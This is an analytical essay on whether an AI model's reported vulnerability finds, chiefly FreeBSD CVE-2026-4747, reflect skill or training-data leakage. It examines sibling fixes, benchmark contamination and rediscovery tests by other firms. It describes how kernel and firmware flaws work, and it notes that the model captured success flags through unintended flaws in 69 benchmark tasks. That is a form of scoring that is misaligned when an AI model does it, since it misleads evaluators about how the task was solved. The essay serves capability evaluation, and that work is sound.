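A hash can show when Anthropic had a document, but not what the model had learned before it started searching. Anthropic addresses this with its third premise, that a model cannot have memorised a zero-day because nobody knew about the flaw when the company collected the training data. If the training data contains the answer to a test, or something close to it, the test measures memory as well as skill, a problem called training-data leakage.

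If a flaw was a zero-day, the model's training data can't have included a published report of it in the same program. But whether a flaw is a zero-day depends only on what that program's maintainers know, and programmers often copy code between programs. The same mistake can therefore be publicly known in one program while it is still a zero-day in another. The mistake behind CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, was publicly known in another program for as long as the FreeBSD flaw existed.

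### Where the FreeBSD flaw came from

Computers that share files over a network send each other remote procedure calls, requests to run a function on another machine. RPCSEC_GSS is a standard way for the receiving machine to check who sent a call. Programmers at the University of Michigan wrote an early implementation, copyrighted 2000. MIT later included a version of it in Kerberos, its software for proving identities on a network.

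MIT (2007) announced on 4 September 2007 that this code contained a memory error, CVE-2007-3999, which the company Tenable had discovered. To check the signature on a message, the faulty function rebuilds the message's header in a fixed-size block of memory and copies in the sender's credentials. The sender chooses the length of the credentials, up to a limit set by an earlier check. That limit is larger than the block, so long credentials overflow into neighbouring memory. The copying happens before the sender has proved any identity, and MIT gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

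MIT's repair checks whether the header and the credentials will fit together and rejects the message if they will not. The first version of the patch still allowed a small overflow, which Kevin Coffman of the University of Michigan and two Sun engineers noticed. MIT published a corrected patch the next day. Other software contained the same function, and MIT warned that programs using its library might be vulnerable too. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists fixes for both MIT's software and a separate library called librpcsecgss, so the repair reached at least one other copy.

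FreeBSD acquired the flaw eleven months after MIT fixed it. According to FreeBSD's change log, the developer Doug Rabson added an RPCSEC_GSS library on 6 August 2008 "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes and fixes of his own. In November he added the authentication code to FreeBSD's kernel. Rabson (2008), in *svn commit*, wrote that he had tested the new code extensively and believed it was stable. His changes did not include MIT's 2007 fix, probably because the Michigan code predated it.

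The kernel file in FreeBSD's source still carries the Michigan copyright notice, and its faulty function closely matches MIT's. The two functions have almost the same name and do the same job. Both reserve the same amount of memory, write the same header fields in the same order, and then copy the credentials under the same inadequate limit. The main difference is where the code runs. In Kerberos the flaw exposed an administration program, while in FreeBSD it exposed the kernel and any program that used the library.

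The repairs match too. In March 2026 the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) added a check in *rpcsec_gss* that the copy will not overflow the block, as MIT had done more than 18 years earlier. Carlini had instead suggested in his report that the block be made large enough for the longest credentials.

Before that repair, FreeBSD's source code already contained a safe version of the function, with the 2007 check, in a directory holding MIT's Kerberos. One of the unsafe copies was in the directory of Rabson's library. The change log for FreeBSD's *librpcsec_gss* shows that a developer added six lines to a file in that directory in August 2025, while switching a related library to MIT's version. The flaw remained there until March 2026.

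The bug had been in FreeBSD for 17 years, counting from when FreeBSD adopted the code, but the mistake itself is older. The figure also makes the mistake seem more obscure than it was, because throughout those 17 years anyone could read a description of it and copy the fix from MIT's website.

### Which model found it, and who chose the file

FreeBSD (2026) credited the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude", without naming the model. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that Carlini had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in work published that February. If Opus 4.6 had found the flaw, Anthropic would have been crediting Mythos Preview with an older model's work. Carlini then wrote to the blog to confirm that he had used Mythos Preview, and the blog revised its account.

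In a second email he explained that he had built a scaffold for finding vulnerabilities in Linux, replaced Linux with FreeBSD, and started the run. Mythos Preview found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He then used a separate scaffold in which the model wrote the attack.

These details matter for leakage because a person can also pass on the answer. If Carlini had known about the 2007 repair and directed the model to the matching FreeBSD file, the find would be weak evidence of the model's skill. flyingpenguin describes the choice of the RPCSEC_GSS code as a human one, but the emails, as the blog reports them, mention only the choice of FreeBSD. Carlini and colleagues describe a search of several hours through hundreds of kernel files.

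Carlini's message to the maintainers, which Anthropic later published, also suggests that he did not know the history. He worried that he had missed something obvious, because "this feels like something that would have been caught". If he had known that MIT had fixed the same mistake, he could have cited the fix as confirmation, but his message doesn't mention it. Neither do the launch post or FreeBSD's advisory. This is good evidence about what Carlini knew, but it does not show what the model had retained from its training.

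### Degrees of prior exposure

A model can meet something close to the answer in several ways, and they leave it with different amounts of work to do.

| What the training data may contain | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | Published walkthroughs for attacking known Linux flaws | Repeat or adapt the published method |
| A sibling fix | MIT's 2007 repair of the code that FreeBSD copied | Recognise the related code and notice that the repair is missing |
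| A report that nobody recognised as a security problem | The PHP bug reported in 2020 as seemingly harmless | Show that an attacker could use the bug |
| Other examples of the same class of mistake | The kinds of error behind the OpenBSD flaw | Find a new instance and work out what it allows |

Anthropic has documented a few cases in which Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs while attacking known Linux flaws, so it had been exposed to the exact answer. The model may have drawn on such sources in other cases without mentioning them. The documented cases involve attacks on known flaws, not the discovery of new ones, but they show that the model can remember and use specific security write-ups.

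The FreeBSD flaw is the clearest known case of a flaw with a sibling fix, meaning an earlier repair in related code, though nobody has shown that the model used that fix. The accounts of the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws mention no sibling fix, but neither did Anthropic's account of the FreeBSD flaw. Finding out whether one exists requires tracing where the code came from and checking whether other copies were fixed.

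For PHP, a model could have trained on the 2020 report if it was public, but it would not have learned from the report that the bug was dangerous. A Linux flaw that Anthropic used in a demonstration shows how much work can remain after such a report. In November 2024 the kernel fuzzer syzkaller reported a flaw in code that manages sets of Internet addresses, and classified it as an error that reads outside the reserved memory. The same mistake also let a program write outside that memory, which is usually more dangerous, but the detection tool reports only the first bad access. Given this flaw, Mythos Preview took half a day and under $1,000 to build an attack that took full control of the machine. Anthropic supplied the flaw, and Linux's developers had already repaired it, so this was not a discovery, but turning an understated report into a working attack still took considerable skill.

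Old flaws can also serve as leads, as Esser's 2004 vulnerability did when Calif searched PHP. People made the connection to the earlier flaw in that search, whereas in the FreeBSD search the model would have had to make any such connection itself or find it in the files it read.

Every capable model has seen many examples of the common classes of bug. The OpenBSD flaw combines a missing range check with arithmetic that goes wrong for extreme values, and programmers have known about both kinds of error for decades. The difficult part was seeing that the two mistakes, one of them normally harmless, could together crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues attribute the success of language models partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and they note that most people who find vulnerabilities also reuse known classes. Almost no human discovery would count as skilled if finding a bug from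 a familiar class did not.

The difference between a sibling fix and a familiar class is one of degree. FreeBSD's function is nearly identical to MIT's. If a programmer had written FreeBSD's version from the same design but with new names and a different layout, the 2007 repair would have been a less direct clue. The more a copy differs from the original, the better the model has to understand the code to see that they share a flaw.

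### Retrieval or expert work

Flyingpenguin makes the strongest case against the find, stating that the training data contained the 2007 fix and calling the discovery "just retrieval". That is right only if the fix was in the data, the model retained it, reading FreeBSD's code prompted the model to recall it, and the model would probably have missed the flaw without that memory.

The fix was very probably in the training data, because MIT's advisory has been on a public website since 2007 and the repaired source code is freely available. But the blog offers no evidence for its claim, and a model does not retain everything it was trained on. The repaired function also contains no flaw, so to benefit from it, the model would have to recall either the advisory or the added check, and then detect that FreeBSD's version lacked the check.

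The last condition is the hardest to believe. Copying data into a block of memory without checking that it fits is one of the oldest and best-known programming errors, so a model that reads the function carefully can find the flaw without remembering Kerberos. Flyingpenguin's other main objection is that small, cheap models also detect the flaw when AISLE tests them on it. Small models have less capacity to memorise an obscure advisory, so their success suggests that general knowledge of this error is enough, although they may have trained on the advisory too.

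In the model's favour, the fix had been public for more than 18 years, and nobody had applied it to FreeBSD. Security researchers often search for unfixed copies of known flaws, a practice called variant analysis, and a person who found this bug that way would get credit for good work. Remembering a relevant case is part of expertise in most professions, as when a doctor diagnoses a rare disease by recalling an old journal article.

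The 18 years are weaker evidence of difficulty than they appear. MIT's 2007 warning covered its own releases and programs that used its library. FreeBSD's later copy came from the Michigan code, so the warning did not cover it. Rabson had not yet added that code to FreeBSD when people were responding to the advisory in September 2007, so there was nothing there to fix. The best chance to catch the bug came when he imported the code. After that, somebody would have needed a reason to compare two functions in different projects, or to read the FreeBSD function closely for its own sake.

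A competent programmer comparing the two versions would quickly see which one lacks the check. The flaw's long survival therefore shows that people seldom make such comparisons and that FreeBSD's reviewers either did not read this function or read it carelessly, not that the flaw was hard to recognise. Anthropic's point about scale holds whether the model works from memory or by reading the code.

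Whether the model relied on memory or on reading the code hardly matters to FreeBSD's users, who get the same repair, but it matters more for predicting what the model will find next. A model that relies on remembered fixes to related code should do well on code with well-documented relatives, such as operating systems that have exchanged code for decades, and much worse on a program that one company wrote from scratch and never published. A model that recognises unsafe copying by reading should find it in both. The single FreeBSD find fits either description, so it cannot support a general claim about how the model would perform on unfamiliar code.

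It is harder to argue that Mythos Preview recalled its attack from training data than that it recalled the bug. Carlini told flyingpenguin that the launch post presents the FreeBSD flaw as an example of exploitation, which means building a working attack, and not of discovery. MIT's advisory would have been little help with exploitation because it concerned an ordinary program, and FreeBSD's kernel is a different environment to attack. MIT had received a demonstration of the 2007 flaw but believed that nobody was circulating the demonstration publicly.

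Carlini's distinction is fair, but it leaves open the question about discovery. The launch post also credits the model with identifying the flaw autonomously and draws a lesson from people having overlooked it for 17 years. That lesson is about finding the flaw, and readers would have judged it differently if the post had mentioned the 2007 repair.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The log of the run that found the flaw would be the most direct evidence, but neither the launch post nor the public record of the find includes it. If the model named Kerberos or CVE-2007-3999 before it identified the missing check, recall almost certainly helped it find the flaw. If it named them only afterwards, it may have found the flaw by reading the code and then noticed the resemblance.

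The absence of the old flaw from the model's log is weaker evidence against recall than a mention would be for it, because a model can use what it remembers without writing it down. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start with a 50% probability that recall contributed, and that a model names the old flaw in 60% of runs where recall contributes and in 2% of runs where it does not. If the model names the flaw in its log, the probability that recall contributed rises to about 97%. If it does not, the probability falls only to about 29%.

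The log would also record which files the model opened. Anthropic ran the search without Internet access, so the model could not have looked up MIT's advisory, but it could have read MIT's repaired function if the copy of FreeBSD it searched included it. Carlini tested his attacks on version 14.4 and confirmed the flaw in several other versions, including the main development branch, but Anthropic's account does not identify the source code that the model read. Using a clue from a neighbouring directory would be closer to ordinary investigation, not training-data leakage, since a human auditor could have compared the same two files.

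Anthropic could search its training data for the advisory and the repaired code. Finding them would show that the model could have learned of the old flaw. Anthropic could also ask the model about CVE-2007-3999 without showing it any source code, and a correct description would show that it had retained the information. Neither result would prove that the model used that information while searching FreeBSD.

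Researchers could test this by renaming the function and its variables, removing the copyright notice, and rearranging the lines without changing what the program does. If the model were relying on memory of the Michigan code, it should find the flaw less often in the altered version.

The disguise might also make the code harder to understand, so the experiment would need a comparison group of flaws with no known sibling fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model finds the flaws in each group in 30% of runs on the original code. After the disguise, the rate falls to 25% for the comparison group and 10% for the group with sibling fixes. The harder code would account for a drop of 5 percentage points in each group. Recall would account for an estimated 15 more points in the group with sibling fixes, or half of its original success rate. If both groups fell to 25%, there would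 be no sign that recall had helped.

Researchers could also show the model MIT's repaired function without saying that it was safe. A model that merely associates the function with an old vulnerability might report the flaw despite the check, while one that tracks the lengths through the code should determine that the repair works. Passing would be good evidence of understanding, but memory could still have helped the model decide which lines to examine.

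Researchers could extend this inquiry to the other findings that Anthropic has made public. For each one, they could trace where the code came from and check whether the bug had already been fixed in a related copy. This would show whether FreeBSD is an unusual case or one of many. If a large share of the bugs had such earlier fixes, that would not prove the model recalled them, but it would make the experiment with disguised code much more important. If the share was small, this form of leakage could explain only a few of the finds, whatever happened in FreeBSD.

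### How benchmarks control for leakage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Most security benchmarks use known flaws, because researchers need to know the right answers. This makes leakage, where the answers appear in a model's training data, a constant problem. Researchers often respond by using only flaws made public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

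In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. They selected 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training-data cutoff of any model in the test. Each model had eight attempts at each contract to find a vulnerability and write an attack that stole the money in a simulation.

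Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12 contracts. It stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. Reports of these attacks could not have been in its training data, so the result is much better evidence of skill than success on old and widely discussed flaws. Twelve is a small sample, however. A model with a true success rate of 78% on such contracts would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 12. The dollar total is a poor measure of skill because one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh several harder ones.

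A cutoff date also fails to exclude sibling fixes. CVE-2026-4747 became public in March 2026, so a benchmark with the same date rule would count it as unseen, although MIT had described the same mistake in 2007. This can also happen with smart contracts. Their developers often reuse one another's code, so a contract attacked in 2026 may contain a mistake that somebody described in a related contract years before. Cheng and colleagues do not report checking for such cases.

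Researchers can also give the model the flaw and measure only what it does next. Cheng and colleagues also report results from two academic benchmarks that do this. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and supplies the repair for each. ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and projects in OSS-Fuzz, and supplies a description and a demonstration of each. A model gains nothing by remembering where these flaws are, because it has already been told, but it could still remember a published attack.

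The differences between models suggest that remembering public write-ups of old flaws is not enough to exploit those flaws. In ExploitBench's standard set-up, Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 program for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The write-ups were available to the developers of all these models, so the older models should have done better if remembering them were enough. This comparison does not fully control for leakage, because a newer model may have trained on more write-ups or remember them more accurately.

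ExploitGym also shows that you can't tell from a success alone how a model achieved it. On 226 tasks, Mythos Preview captured the hidden text that marks a successful attack, but on 69 of those it used a flaw other than the intended one. If the researchers hadn't checked which flaw the model used, they would have counted those 69 as successes with the flaw they had supplied.

Researchers can also compare a model's attack with published ones. For one V8 flaw from 2023, the known attacks worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had privately discussed the technique it used with someone who had written an earlier attack, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique. This is strong evidence that the model did not copy a published attack, but it is only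 one example, which the benchmark's creators chose to examine closely.

In their launch post, Carlini and colleagues made a related argument about the known Linux flaws. They accepted that Mythos Preview might be drawing on prior knowledge, but thought this unlikely because its attacks on new flaws were equally sophisticated. Comparing old and new flaws is a sensible way to look for leakage, but most of the new attacks were secret at the time, so outsiders could not check that the two groups were equally difficult.

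Leakage can also come from the test environment. A model given an old program with its full version history may be able to read the later commit that repairs the flaw it is supposed to find. Researchers can prevent this by supplying only the files as they were on a particular date. That would not have been enough for a version of FreeBSD with MIT's Kerberos, because the current files included the repaired function. Before treating such a flaw as unseen, researchers would also have to search the rest of the source code for related copies and the public record for earlier repairs to them.

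## Can other models and other teams find the same bugs?

Finding a bug is good evidence of unusual skill only if less capable models would probably have missed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model finds a bug in 60% of its searches. If a weak model finds it in 1%, the strong model is 60 times as likely to find it, so finding the bug clearly distinguishes the two. If the weak model finds it in 50%, the strong model is only 1.2 times as likely to find it, so finding the bug hardly distinguishes them.

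Comparing another model with Mythos Preview is fair only if both face the same task. Mythos Preview started with the source code of a whole operating system. Anyone trying to reproduce its findings already knows which function contains the flaw, and may show another model only that function or ask a question that points to the answer. After Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, several people tested other models on the best-known bugs Mythos Preview had found. Success rates ranged from almost nothing to 100%, and much of the difference came from how much of the search the testers had already done for the model.

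### An easy bug and a harder one

Most of these tests used the FreeBSD flaw, which is simply a missing length check, and the harder OpenBSD flaw.

The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiving computer can report which stretches have arrived, so that the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that OpenBSD never checked whether a reported stretch began too early. This omission is normally harmless, but byte numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so OpenBSD uses the difference between two numbers to decide which comes first. That comparison fails when the numbers are extremely far apart. One report could therefore pass two tests that should exclude each other. OpenBSD would then delete every gap on its list and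 try to attach a new one to an entry that no longer existed, which crashed the machine.

### Recognising a flaw in the right function

Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, published his tests within two days of Anthropic's announcement, so the models he used can't have trained on it. Most were small models that anyone can download. He showed eight models the faulty FreeBSD function, told them that it handles network data whose length the sender controls, and asked each for a security assessment. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) at a time.

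The same eight models differed more on the OpenBSD function. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain of reasoning and proposed a fix much like OpenBSD's own. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. The other six failed. One of them, Qwen3 32B, had judged the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly but declared the OpenBSD code robust.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a similar test with plainer instructions. Semgrep sells a tool that searches code for security flaws. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus eight attempts each, asking them only to find the vulnerability. When it showed them the OpenBSD function alone, they named the parts of the flaw this often:

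| Part of the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that named it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The missing check | 32 |
| The crash at the end | 29 |
| The comparison that fails for extreme numbers | 4 |
| All three | 4 |

Every run of every model except Gemini identified the missing check, but almost none identified the failing comparison. One of the four runs that named all three parts still concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep gave that run full marks for including the right keywords, so the counts measure how often a model mentioned the right ideas, which doesn't always mean it understood them.

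These counts make Fort's OpenBSD result look less impressive. He acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider "wraparound behavior", what happens when the numbers pass the end of the circle and start again. That hint points directly to the part that Semgrep's models nearly always missed. GPT-OSS-120b still had to work out the consequences, and most of the other models failed even with the hint. But Semgrep did not test GPT-OSS-120b, so it is unknown whether it would have succeeded without the hint. A single attempt per model is also weak evidence for ranking them. DeepSeek R1, for example, dismissed the comparison problem in Fort's test but identified it in two of Semgrep's eight runs.

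The two companies' results for the FreeBSD function agree closely. In Semgrep's run-by-run results, 35 of 40 runs identified the flaw at least in outline, and four of the other five were empty responses. Semgrep's written summary is less favorable because it lists five misses and three empty responses for DeepSeek, while the run-by-run results show four successes for that model. No run earned the top grade, which required naming a limit on the data's length or the size of the overflow that the limit allows. A model that sees only this function may have no way to know either.

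Semgrep opens its post by saying that none of the five models found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". For the FreeBSD flaw, that is true only if showing the model the right function counts as such a hint. That is a large hint, but Semgrep's models needed nothing more to recognise the flaw in most runs. The FreeBSD find is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview recognises flaws better than other models. The OpenBSD find is better evidence, because several large models rarely identified how the flaw worked even when shown the function.

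### Finding the function

Semgrep also gave the models the whole file that contains each flaw. This comparison keeps the models and the flaws the same and changes only how much code they have to search:

| Flaw | Code shown | Flaw or its function as the main finding | Function mentioned only as a lesser finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | One function | 35 of 40 | — |
| FreeBSD | Whole file | 2 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
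| OpenBSD | One function | 32 of 40 | — |
| OpenBSD | Whole file | 1 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Models that could recognise a flaw usually overlooked it when other code surrounded it, though they sometimes still got to the right function. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but each time it reported another flaw first. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight runs and made it the main finding in one.

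Semgrep says its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method, but Carlini and colleagues also let the model run the program to check suspected bugs. Running the program can show that the model's first answer is wrong, which gives it a reason to keep looking. Asking for "the" vulnerability also implies that the file has only one, so Semgrep counted every other answer as a miss without checking whether it was a real bug.

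Eight attempts is also a small sample. A model that misses a flaw eight times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 31%, by the 95% bound. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time, but would have an 87% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 attempts. Semgrep's test shows that asking a single question about a whole file is an unreliable way to find these flaws, but it doesn't rule out that the five models could find them with the hundreds of runs that Anthropic could afford.

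Software can also do part of the search for the model. A short program can split a file into functions and present them one at a time, which turns the task that Semgrep's models usually failed into the one they usually passed. Semgrep similarly concludes that models do better when conventional tools first pick out the promising code, though it admits that this conclusion suits its business, since it sells such tools.

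AISLE took a cruder approach in the experiment Fort describes in *System Over Model*. Its scanner doesn't try to choose promising files. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. The scanner then prompts for vulnerabilities and uses several rounds of review to try to discard the false ones. During the review, the models can search the source code for related text but can't run anything. Fort tried the scanner three times with each of six models on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, and it detected the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. That is far better than Semgrep's models did on a whole file, with two main findings in 40 runs, although four of Fort's six models were smaller than most of Semgrep's.

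The scanner's prompts explain some of this. They contain worked examples of memory errors and questions about common mistakes, so they direct attention to the class of bug that includes the FreeBSD flaw. This is legitimate, since Anthropic also concentrated on memory errors, and such prompts are useful for any C file. But it means human security knowledge contributed to the 13 detections.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel (about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines) with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours. The experiments in his post cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and his team used stronger tools to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same subsystem as the flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

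Another was a memory error in FreeBSD's networking code that Fort says was about 26 years old, almost as old as the OpenBSD flaw Anthropic reported. FreeBSD's security team had not yet settled its severity when he wrote. He gave the file to the same six models, and they detected the error in 17 of 19 runs. The test favours small models because a small model originally found the bug, so a bug that only large models can detect would not have been included. Even so, it is a clear example of a decades-old bug that almost any current model can recognise.

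Cheap models also miss some bugs. AISLE had earlier found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL with its full commercial system. Fort reports that the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of them, and that some of the others were not detected by any of the six models.

### Rejecting false leads

A model that flags every function as dangerous will never miss a flaw, so a test of detection should also include safe code. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of Fort's small models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort then gave six models both versions of the function, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b classified both versions correctly every time. The others usually produced the argument that an attacker could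 bypass the new check with a negative length, which is wrong because FreeBSD stores the length in a form that can't be negative.

At those rates, an alarm from these models carries little information, because they are 1.5 times as likely to raise one for the faulty function as for the repaired one. If the same rates applied to 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, the models would report the faulty one along with about 666 safe ones. The true rate of false alarms on ordinary code is surely lower, since the repaired function looks much like a vulnerable one and Fort thinks his prompts encouraged the models to find something. But a kernel has so many functions that even a rate of 1% would produce a very long list of false alarms.

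Adding rounds of review improves matters at some cost in detection. Three models appear in both of Fort's experiments, GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B, and their combined results allow a rough comparison:

| Task | Detected the flaw in the faulty code | Reported the flaw in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| One function, with hints and a single question | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, through AISLE's scanner | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

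Detections may have fallen because there was more code, because reviewers discarded true findings, or both. The figures for repaired code include only false reports of this particular flaw. Fort's count would leave out any other harmless lines the scanner flagged in the same file.

An outside test produced many such complaints. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open models on the part of FreeBSD's kernel that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates and kept 30 after review. It missed the FreeBSD flaw because the model had described a length check that the code doesn't contain. The researcher read all 30 findings against the source and judged only one to be a real defect, an unrelated one that nobody had fixed. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner kept 21 findings.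 The model had spotted the flaw, but the scanner dropped it because only one of three review rounds rated it valid and the other two rated it uncertain.

Repeated runs suggest that small models can usually find the flaw in a realistic search. clearbluejar reran the models on the file that contains it. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeats, so its original miss was one failure in 18. GPT-OSS-20b reviewed its finding 14 more times and upheld it in 11. The researcher already knew which file to repeat, but the scanner treats each file separately, so these rates should be close to what repeated scans of all 50 files would give for this flaw.

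Repeated scans find bugs that a single scan misses, but they also produce more false alarms. Three scans like the one with Gemma could leave up to 90 findings to read, nearly all of them wrong. So clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model traces each finding back to a point that an attacker can reach, and rejects it if there is none. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. The FreeBSD flaw was not among the 30, so it can't have been among the five, although a chart in the post implies that it was. In a separate test, the new stage kept a correct report of the flaw in all five runs. That is encouraging, but clearbluejar knew which bug the stage had to keep when designing it, and teaches a paid course on building such systems.

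The outside firms that review findings for Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of those they examined, while clearbluejar confirmed one in 30. The two efforts differed in many ways besides the model, including Anthropic's sanitizers, screening and much larger budget.

A model that is good at recognising flaws isn't necessarily good at rejecting false leads. Fort also showed more than 25 models a short program that seems to put a user's text into a database command but discards the text first. GPT-OSS-20b correctly called it safe, though it had failed on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, which had recovered the OpenBSD flaw in full, called the harmless program critically vulnerable. The program comes from a well-known public benchmark, so some models may have seen it before, but that would not explain why the stronger model did worse.

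AISLE concludes from its experiments that the system around a model matters more than the model, which is also the company's sales argument. The evidence supports part of this. Scanning everything removes much of the need to judge where to look, and extra review stages remove many false alarms without changing the model. Fort acknowledges that he left some things untested, including discovery with tools that run code. He also accepts that Mythos Preview is probably very capable and that its advantage is clearest in building attacks. When he described the main obstacle to attacking the FreeBSD flaw to the smaller models, none of them found Mythos Preview's way round it, and he did not test the alternatives they proposed.

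Mythos Preview also combined the three skills in a single search, which found the FreeBSD flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Neither Fort nor clearbluejar reports a scan of the whole kernel in which a small model put this flaw at or near the top of a short list, and Fort does not report any scan in which his scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. Their results make it plausible that a well-designed system with a cheap model could find the FreeBSD flaw in a whole-kernel scan and rank it that highly. To test this, someone would have to run the system on the old code without adjusting it to the known answer.

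### Two companies and one firmware flaw

All of these tests began after Anthropic had published the answer, which could have given the testers a hint. Independent rediscovery, in which two parties find the same vulnerability without sharing it, avoids that problem.

The best recent case is a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. The flaw affects machines that load their operating system over a network, and TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, rated it 9.5 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it in early September with an unreleased model. TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October, and Anthropic's *Finding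 and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) followed on 30 November.

The flaw is 18 years old, counting from April 2008, when programmers introduced a faulty length calculation. The first press reports called it 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when new code repeated the mistake in the part that handles IPv6, the newer form of Internet addresses.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's statement that maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. If so, several people had good chances to notice the mistake. But the code also seems to have been in poor condition. The package that contains it had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. The security firm Quarkslab had reported nine other vulnerabilities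 in the package, which became public in January 2024, and SecurityWeek quotes the firm's description of its work as a "cursory inspection". Those nine were in the IPv6 code, which had contained a copy of the 18-year-old mistake since 2010. Quarkslab's researchers evidently did not notice that copy, but finding nine flaws without much effort suggests that the code was neglected.

The two discoveries seem to have been independent. Google found the flaw five months before the public advisory, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic knew of it. Google's system cross-checked candidate findings and tested whether an attacker could reach them, while Anthropic's model worked from the source code without crash records or testing tools. But both teams could have had the same reasons to search this package. Its nine earlier flaws were widely reported, and in February 2026 TianoCore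 ranked it as the package that most urgently needed a maintainer. Public signs like these make two teams more likely to search the same code in the same year, even if neither knows about the other.

### Who found which PHP flaw?

The PHP case is less clear, partly because the sources count the flaws differently. PHP's maintainers published two CVE entries. If OpenAI is right to credit Calif with one flaw and Wiz with both, then both teams found one of them and only Wiz found the other. Sabin likewise reports that OpenAI's model helped discover one of the two.

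Wiz's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes four exploitable bugs, two under each of the two CVE entries. All four arise from the way PHP handles fatal errors, particularly running out of memory. Such an error can leave corrupted data behind after a request ends, and a later request may use it. Wiz says PHP contains other variants of the problem. Calif and Wiz may therefore have found the same bug, different bugs under the same entry, or different bugs with the same underlying cause. The public credits don't show which.

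The sources also disagree on whether Wiz's work was independent. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) gives The PHP Foundation's version, in which Calif discovered the flaws in August and OpenAI, Wiz and another organisation later verified them. That would not be a rediscovery, because someone verifying a report already knows what was found. The two versions could both be true if Wiz found the flaws by itself before helping to check Calif's, but Wiz does not say when it found them. OpenAI's statement carries some weight because it gives more credit to Wiz, which belongs to a rival, than to the firm whose audit OpenAI was paying for. Most likely, both teams discovered at least one of the same flaws.

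Even a fully independent rediscovery in PHP would be weak evidence about differences between models, because Wiz used the same OpenAI model as Calif, along with one of Google's. AI systems were also not the first to come across the bug. The 2024 audit is presumably why the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* calls it a two-year-old bug that had stumped developers. Wiz says the models mainly helped by making it practical to build attacks that had been at the limit of what human researchers could do.

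### Rediscovery before AI

People independently found the same vulnerabilities long before they used language models. Two studies from 2017 are the usual reference points for how often this happens. The research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and the attacks built on them, and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports in the public records of browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that someone else finds 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

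The estimates differ largely because they come from different kinds of samples. Owners of a secret collection want vulnerabilities that nobody else will find, and they discard the ones that become public. Browser makers pay for reports, so many people search the same code at the same time. Fewer people search EDK II than a browser, so RAND's figure is the closer comparison, although no rate from other software fits EDK II exactly.

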